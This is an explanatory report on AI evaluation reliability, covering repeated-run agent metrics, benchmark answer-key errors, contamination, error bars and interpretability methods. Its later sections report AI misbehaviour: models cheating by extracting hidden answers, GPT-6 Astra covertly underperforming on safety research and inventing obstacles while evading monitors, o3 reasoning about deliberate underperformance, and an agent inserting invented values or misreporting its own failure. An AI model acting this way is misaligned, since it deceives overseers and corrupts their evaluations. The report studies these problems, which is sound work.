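Their own system, ReproFuse, fixes the order of the additions instead. The order depends only on the dimensions of the matrices, so every GPU follows the same steps. ReproFuse also avoids the specialised circuits whose rounding differs between generations of GPU. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem gave different text on different GPUs, and its final answer was still the same. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to a part of the calculation that ReproFuse doesn't yet control. The system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, so exact agreement doesn't have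 to be slower than approximate agreement. The tests covered only Nvidia GPUs.

Cooper and colleagues describe another system, LLM-42, which generates text quickly, checks it against a slower deterministic calculation, and goes back to redo the text if the results differ. The provider runs the extra computation only for requests that need repeatable answers.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead of the software. They trained it further with a penalty whenever the gap between its top two token scores was too small:

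penalty = max(0, *m* − gap)

The penalty is zero once the gap reaches *m*, which they set to twice the largest rounding differences they normally saw. Wider gaps should make swaps rarer without slowing the model down. On GSM8K, 38.1% of answers changed with batch size, compared with 53.8% after ordinary further training. But accuracy was also lower, at 33.1% compared with 35.9%, and the benefit didn't carry over to programming problems.

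The training made near-ties less common but couldn't eliminate them, and the remaining swaps occurred at gaps about as large as before. The training is therefore a poor choice for anyone who needs a guarantee. The experiment used a model with only half a billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones.

### The case against forced determinism

Joshi and colleagues argue that determinism is the wrong goal. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and showing only one hides the rest. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing another customer's booking, a single deterministic test will probably miss it, while several hundred random samples would probably find it. Determinism could also help attackers, because a trick that works once would work every time. Some methods also depend on variety, such as generating several solutions to a problem and choosing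 the most common answer.

This is a good argument against judging a model by one answer per question, but a weaker one against deterministic kernels. A tester who uses those kernels at a higher temperature and records each seed will still get varied samples, and can replay any that reveals a problem. Variation caused by server load is also a poor substitute for deliberate sampling, because it affects only near-ties and nobody controls how often it occurs.

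Joshi and colleagues prefer stable probabilities and stable meaning to identical text. That preference is reasonable for most of the airline's requirements and is close to Verma's two looser standards. The airline could run its live service on faster, less repeatable software and keep a deterministic version for investigating failures, provided it checks that both make the same decisions at about the same rates.

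### Random seeds in training

Chance also affects training, which usually starts from random numbers and presents the examples in random order. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. On new sentences that swapped subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The standard test didn't show which copies had learned to use word order. BERT is much smaller than current models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to them. But a vendor that retrains a model with the same data and gets the same score still needs to test the new version on the unusual cases that matter to its customers.

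## Experiments that give agents the same task repeatedly

Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks an agent completes in a single run, which doesn't show whether it would complete the same tasks again. To find out, researchers give the agent each task several times.

### What an average hides

Suppose an erratic refund agent and a consistent one each get 90% of requests right on a test with 100 tasks. The erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the consistent one always solves the same 90. If the test is run eight times, the erratic agent solves about 43% of the tasks (0.9⁸) in all eight runs, while the consistent agent solves 90%.

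Researchers use several measures to tell such agents apart. For a task that an agent completes with probability *p*, pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An outcome-consistency score measures how well the results of repeated runs agree, whether they are successes or failures. The variance of a single success-or-failure result is *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

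outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it is equally likely to succeed or fail. Researchers average each measure over all the tasks in a test.

| Measure | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 99.999999% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

The erratic agent looks better on pass@8 and worse on pass^8, so the right measure depends on how people will use the agent. pass@k suits work in which someone can easily check every attempt and keep a good one, such as writing a proof that a computer can verify. An airline customer gets only one decision, so pass^k is more relevant to the refund agent. Pan and colleagues also recommend reporting how often all *k* runs succeed, because average accuracy measures a system's capability rather than its dependability.

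Testers have to estimate these measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so 60% is a better estimate of pass^2 than the 64% obtained by squaring the 80% success rate.

### Fifteen models, tested five times

The broadest study of this kind is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser and five colleagues at Princeton University. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes, found four concerns common to these fields, and defined twelve metrics for AI agents.

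| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency (4 metrics) | Whether repeated runs agree in their outcome, the types of action taken, the order of the actions, and the resources used |
| Robustness (3) | How much of the agent's normal accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or the user rewords the request |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines both |
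| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out because an average could make an agent look acceptable even if it causes a disaster 1% of the time.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second was τ-bench's airline test, reduced to 26 tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, at a temperature of zero where the provider allowed that setting.

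To test robustness to wording, the researchers had another language model rewrite each request in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. To test robustness to faults, they made a fifth of tool calls fail, for example by timing out or returning a server error. They also changed the names of data fields and the formats of dates and times. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. To assess safety, they had a language model check the record of each run for violations, such as refunding the wrong amount or failing to verify a customer's identity.

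### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and barely visible ones on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline test's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent searching the open web can go wrong in many more ways.

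Agents often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to use the same types of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computation varied widely, especially on GAIA. An airline could tolerate an agent that looks up database records in a different order each time, but if the agent's decisions varied, two customers with the same booking would get different answers.

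Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to approach a task. The scoring formula could also contribute, because it gives consistent failure a high score. A small model that never solves a hard task scores 1 on it, while a larger model that solves it half the time scores 0, even though the larger model is more useful. Consistency scores are therefore hard to interpret without accuracy figures.

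Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some recent models did worse than older ones. Calibration alone is not enough for an airline that wants to send doubtful cases to its staff. An agent that reports 70% confidence in every decision and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which decisions are likely to be wrong. Even after the improvement on the airline tasks, most models' ratings were no better than chance for choosing which results to accept. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

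Most models handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Rewording reduced accuracy more on GAIA, where misreading a question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy when the airline tasks were reworded.

The fault test may have been too mild to compare directly with rewording. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error to the agent. The chance of recovery is 30% on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about 10% of the time, so only about 2% of all calls would end in an error that the agent has to handle. An agent that makes ten calls would have about an 80% chance of encountering no errors.

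The latest models broke fewer rules than earlier ones. On the airline tasks, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is the failure the airline's reliability requirement is meant to limit.

### How much weight the study can bear

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work. They also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A different scaffold could change the results. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and consistency isn't always desirable. For example, people who use an agent to brainstorm want different ideas each time.

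The airline results also rest on only 26 tasks. Each task counts for almost four percentage points, so modest differences between models may be due to chance. Running each task five times gives only a rough estimate of its success rate and inflates the consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it would score 0.2 on average, because five runs can't split evenly and sometimes all agree by luck.

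Some of the measured inconsistency may also come from outside the agent's reasoning. Rounding and server load can change a model's output even at a temperature of zero, and the reasoning models didn't let users set the temperature. On the airline test, the simulated customer's messages can also differ between runs. This makes the test more realistic, since real customers vary too, but it means the score doesn't isolate the agent's contribution.

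The newest model in the paper is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026, so the study doesn't show whether the models released that autumn closed the gap. In late November, the findings page of the project's online dashboard, Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, had the same conclusions and listed no newer models.

### Whether better models make reliability tests unnecessary

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that agents will become reliable as they become more capable. An agent that gets everything right is automatically consistent, and it can correctly claim complete confidence. On this view, developers should keep improving accuracy instead.

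Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of a perfect agent but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect agents to keep falling short because researchers design harder tests as models improve. While agents remain imperfect, two with the same accuracy can differ in whether their failures are predictable enough for engineers to fix or work around.

The objection holds only if an agent is close to perfect, and we can calculate how close. For an agent with average accuracy *a*, the share of tasks solved in all eight runs lies between *a*⁸, when every task has the same chance of failure, and *a*, when the agent always solves some tasks and always fails the rest.

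| Average accuracy | Lowest possible pass^8 | Highest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

An assessor learns a lot from repeated runs when an agent is 90% accurate, but little beyond what the average already shows when it is 99.9% accurate, the level the airline requires. This holds only for the wording and conditions tested. An agent could handle 99.9% of neatly written requests but far fewer of those typed in a hurry at a departure gate, so robustness is worth testing even at very high accuracy.

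### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has produced the best-known evidence on how success rates change as models improve. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of each software task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

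These horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best models had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. In six runs at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have agreed on only about 3% of them. GPT-5 was therefore much closer to the consistent agent than to the erratic one.

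METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates and expects the same at higher success rates. This supports the objection, because it means that an agent's chance of completing a task of a given length rises as its horizons grow. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an idea of how long this could take. If *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

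1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

GPT-5's two horizons imply a *β* of about 0.8. If *β* stays the same, raising success on 25-minute tasks from 80% to 99% takes nearly six doublings of the horizon, and raising it to 99.9% takes nearly ten. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. At that rate, reaching 99% would take almost two years from GPT-5's release in August 2025, and reaching 99.9% would take a little over three.

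This extrapolation is fragile. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* noticed that the two trends may also be diverging. ErnestScribbler's (2026) *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

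The count of successes can also depend on what the testers accept as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated.

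METR's tasks are also easier to specify and score than most work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, includes more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, models kept improving on tasks that a computer can check but were weaker on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

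### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of tests, which gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Each task had a list of criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task.

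The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that this is still a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

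Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so even the best benchmark scores didn't mean a model could meet that standard.

The trial supports the premise of Rabanser and colleagues' reply, that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. It is weaker evidence that reliability needs its own measures, because the scores measure the quality of the work and don't separate tasks a model can't do from tasks it does only some of the time. Epoch's tasks also involve much more judgement than most refund requests, so a refund agent could approach perfect accuracy sooner.

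Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates making these charts. An agent that usually succeeds can be good enough for this work, because someone can discard a bad chart before publication. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the standard should be much higher when an agent acts without review, and that companies should set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent do so. The airline could start by having staff approve every refund, then stop requiring approval only for the kinds of request that the agent handles correctly in every repeated run, including when customers word them badly.

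## Whether published test results hold up

An airline can't afford to test every model on the market on hundreds of repeated tasks, so it would probably start with the benchmark scores that vendors and researchers publish. Even honestly reported scores can mislead, because the benchmark may be faulty and few people check benchmarks for faults.

### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the property its designers want to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that presented language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024.

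| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the property to be measured | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Reusing old material causes subtler problems. For example, AIME is an exam taken without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it is therefore poor evidence of how the model handles awkward numbers.

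The review's counts are approximate. For the 46 papers that had two expert readers, the readers' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

τ-bench is more realistic than most of these benchmarks, but its score can still hide what an airline needs to know. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equally likely to solve a task in all five runs, yet GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often.

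### Errors in the answer key

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked every τ-bench task by hand for *SABER* and found errors in the answer keys. One key requires the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, but the airline's policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking. This customer doesn't want to do either, so an agent that follows the policy fails the task. Other keys named the wrong passengers or accepted only one of several valid orders of steps. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, they found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

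Cuadron and colleagues corrected the keys, added missing details to the customers' instructions, and tested three models on both versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place on the original test to first on the corrected version. With only 50 tasks, the original order could easily be due to chance, but GPT-5's later 20-point lead over Qwen3-Thinking is less likely to be. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions making the tasks easier.

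Kirgis and colleagues audited the same tasks before they knew of this work and found problems in 25. With those tasks removed, agents solved an average of 40.0% of tasks in all five runs, up from 20.8%. However, Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises scores whether or not the tasks are faulty. Such a search also tends to miss answer keys that accept bad work. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, has the same weakness because it examined only the tasks that one agent had failed.

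A random sample avoids this bias. *SALUS* (2026) reports a manual check of 200 randomly chosen tasks from BIRD, a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. The check found errors in 68 tasks (34%), which implies a rate of about 28–40% for all 1,534. BIRD's maintainers later updated the benchmark, in November 2025, but changed only 21 of the 68.

Other benchmarks have far fewer errors. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used software to check 168 benchmarks for errors. It flagged major problems in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam but in only 5 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond, another set of hard science questions. Some of the flagged problems may be false alarms.

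Audits can fail too. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check for whether formatting changes affect a model's score. On two well-known multiple-choice benchmarks, none of the changes reached the prompts that the scoring program built, so the check would have shown a perfectly stable score. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes cases where the program that wrote the answer key and the program that rechecked it had the same error, so they agreed on a wrong answer.

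### Leaked answers and two abandoned coding tests

A model can also score well because its training data included the answers. This problem, known as contamination, is one reason OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. For each problem, a model has to write a fix that passes tests it isn't given. Both the problems and the human-written fixes are public.

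OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how the company checked whether models had already seen the test problems. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the details of each problem, including the correct fix, and 15 turns to get another model to reproduce what it had memorized. A judge model looked for details that the other model had supplied itself, and in the worst cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix from a short hint, Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem and its fix from the identification number alone.

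Success on an unfair task is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it.

If a model can accurately recite a test's answers, that is strong evidence that they leaked into its training data. Failure to recite them is much weaker evidence against a leak, because the model may still have learned something useful from answers it can't recite.

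Some of the tests were also faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently and found serious flaws in about 82 (59.4%). Many tests rejected correct fixes because they required details missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. If nobody could solve those 82 problems fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

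In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249. An independent audit described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* classed 15–24% of tasks as unsolvable.

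If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 73%, even by the lower of OpenAI's two counts. One model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some broken tasks. Some of these tasks have tests that are too lenient. On others, models may have guessed the missing requirement or found the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the coding test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

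The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work, repaired their benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit that required a known correct solution to each task to run reliably within the time and computing limits. The maintainers released the accepted repairs as version 2.1. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, so developers need to rerun earlier models on the new one.

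Keeping test questions secret is the most direct protection against leaks. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key, and they found many of the errors in τ-bench and BIRD.

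### Why 100 questions can't separate 80% from 84%

Even a perfect benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its designers could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out how to calculate the resulting uncertainty. If a model gets a fraction *p* of *n* independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 questions, the standard error is 4.0 points for a score of 80% and 3.7 points for a score of 84%. The standard error of the difference is √(4.0² + 3.7²), or about 5.4 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the second model could be from 7 points worse to 15 points better. A tester would need about 1,400 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

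Comparing the two models question by question usually gives a narrower interval, because both tend to get the same questions wrong. But the difference here still wouldn't be statistically significant, even in the most favourable case, where the second model gets everything right that the first does, plus four more questions. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and four tosses all land the same way one time in eight, which is more often than the usual threshold of one in 20.

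The formula also fails when questions come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 points when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 points when allowing for the groups. By that measure, the 9,622 questions measure a model's score only about as precisely as 1,000 independent ones would.

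Repeated answers to one question also form a group. They reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, in which the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half. Unlimited attempts would reduce it by only two-thirds. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which going from one attempt to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Testers with a fixed budget often learn more by varying the questions or their wording than by repeating the same ones.

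Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the inconsistency, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly across the questions from one-third to 1. On average it gets 67% right. At a temperature of zero it always gives its more probable answer, which is correct for every question where its chance of being right was above one-half, or 75% of them. An airline that tested the model at zero but ran it at the original temperature would get a score eight points lower than the test result. If the airline plans to run its agent at zero, it should use that setting in the test.

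NIST's statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. Many disputes about error bars come from confusing them. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The airline needs to know generalized accuracy, because its customers will ask questions that aren't in the benchmark.

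The guidance recommends considering a model that estimates an ability for each AI system and a difficulty for each question. This often gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. It can also reveal differences that a single average hides, like the one between the consistent and erratic refund agents. NIST's *New Report* gives an example in which AI systems averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The systems were more consistent on each table question than on each logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another.

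These methods are old, and *evalci* (2026) offers them as a free software library, so cost doesn't explain why only 16% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any of them. But an error bar accounts only for chance variation in the sample. If a third of the answer key is wrong, adding more questions of the same kind narrows the error bar without correcting the score.

### Models that treat a test differently

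Statistical methods also assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real work. By 2025, many models could often tell the two apart. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested this using 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate a test transcript as more test-like than a real one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. The true share could be higher, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. Both results predate the current generation of models.

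When a model recognises a test, that matters only if it changes what the model does. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would be penalised. In another case, it considered underperforming and then answered honestly. A pass-or-fail score would make the first case look like a lack of ability and would not show that the model had considered underperforming in the second.

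OpenAI measured a related effect in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), after its staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company gave the model matched coding tasks that differed in their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was described as research on AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was described as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it.

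An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, which makes it unlikely that the safety version was simply harder. The later model's gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, and the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. It says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

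This experiment varied the stated purpose of the work but not the cues that the model was being tested. Still, someone who had seen only the 10% result would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. A score is evidence of how a model performs under the framing the tester used, and applying it to another framing requires a separate argument or test.

Suppose the refund agent recognises 80% of test requests as tests and never makes a mistake on them. After 3,000 test requests without a failure, the airline would appear to have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But only the 600 requests the agent didn't recognise would be informative about how it treats real customers, and 600 requests without a failure support a limit of only about 1 in 200 at the same confidence. The airline couldn't detect this problem from the results, and more tests of the same kind would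 have the same flaw.

The calculation assumes the worst case. Cancelling a flight raises fewer ethical doubts than teaching a model to evade monitors, so the airline has little reason to expect a gap as large as OpenAI's. It can still check cheaply by replaying real requests with customers' details changed, and by running pairs of requests that are identical except for signs of a test, such as an obviously invented name. These pairs can show only the effects of signs that someone thought to vary, so the airline should also compare the failure rate in its tests with the rate among real requests that its staff have reviewed.

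### Repeating published research

Many claims about AI in research papers have failed when other people checked them. A common cause is leakage, in which a researcher mistakenly lets information from the test data reach a model during training. For example, the same patient's scans may appear in both the training and the test data. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found such errors in 294 papers across 17 fields. By 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields.

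These counts don't give an error rate, because they come from reviews meant to find mistakes. But a mistake can have a large effect on a particular conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers on predicting civil wars and found that, once they corrected the leakage, complex machine-learning models did no better than decades-old statistical methods.

Other results can't be repeated because the model is no longer available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that researchers had used in about 100 papers. After protests, OpenAI kept access open for research. Anyone can store a model whose parameters are public, but when a company runs the model on its own servers, publishing an experiment's code and data isn't enough to make it repeatable, because the company can withdraw the model. Later researchers can then only test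 whether the finding holds for a different model.

AI agents have made it much easier to check a paper's results by rerunning its code. CORE-Bench tests agents on this by giving them the code and data from a published paper and asking them to report the results. The best agent solved 21% of the hardest tasks when the benchmark appeared in 2024. In December 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 reached 95%, after a manual review found that the grading was too strict. Kirgis and colleagues attribute an underestimate of 17 points to answer ranges that were too narrow.

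An agent can also produce a result without doing the work. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 ran into errors in a paper's code, edited the file and inserted invented values. Anyone who relies on an agent for this work therefore needs to check its log as well as its answer.

Rebuilding an experiment from the paper alone is harder. In PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, agents had to write their own code for 20 machine-learning papers, and the best averaged 21%. Models have improved greatly since then. Rerunning the original code and rebuilding the experiment also test different things. An agent that reruns code containing a leakage error will get the same inflated score as the original researchers, and can correctly report that the result is reproducible. To find the error, it has to check how the researchers separated the training data from the test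 data.

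## Experiments on methods that look inside a model

A test score shows how often a model succeeds, but not how it does so. The refund agent could pass every test because it applies the policy, or because it approves polite customers, who happened to be the ones with valid claims in the test. Researchers try to tell such cases apart by examining activations, the numbers a model calculates while producing its output. They have many methods for this, and much recent research has examined whether the methods work.

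### The main methods

Some feature attribution methods score each part of an input by masking it and measuring how much the output changes. Others calculate a gradient, which is how fast the output would change if that part changed slightly.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a fact from a model's activations. To test whether the refund agent represents that a customer has insurance, a researcher could record its activations in thousands of conversations, label each conversation by whether the customer was insured, and train a probe on most of them. If the probe correctly predicts the labels of the remaining conversations, the activations contain the information, but the agent may not use it.

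Probes can only find facts that someone thought to look for. Researchers would like to read off everything a network represents, but single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a vision model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A popular theory is that networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons because each concept corresponds to a pattern of activity across many neurons, called a direction.

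A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a second network that learns a long list of directions *d* and approximates each set of activations *x* as a weighted sum of them:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Training usually minimises the squared error of this sum plus a penalty on the weights *z*, which pushes most of them to zero. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 directions for a model with about 2 billion parameters. That is too many to study by hand, so another language model usually describes each direction from examples of text that activate it.

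Circuit discovery is a search for the parts of a network that carry out a task. A researcher switches off a component, or replaces its activations with those from another input, and checks whether the output changes. The components that affect the output form a circuit, which the researcher then tries to interpret.

Newer tools translate activations into text. Anthropic's Jacobian lens shows the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. It relies on the average effect of small changes in activations on later results, taken over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions add a lot of noise to this average. Their improved version mostly discards the noisy groups of positions and filters out spurious words.

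### Explanations without an answer key

Researchers can check an image classifier's label by looking at the photograph, but they usually can't check an explanation directly, because nobody knows how the network reached its output. They therefore rely on indirect evidence, which often doesn't fully support their claims.

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual evidence for several methods with the claims researchers base on it. The table includes some of the paper's examples and also covers probes.

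| Method | What the usual evidence shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain the information | Whether the network uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few directions at a time can approximate the activations | Whether a different list would do as well |
| Description of a direction | It predicts which texts activate the direction | Whether the direction affects the output in the way described |
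| Circuit | Switching it off changes the output on the tested inputs | Whether another circuit could also account for the output |

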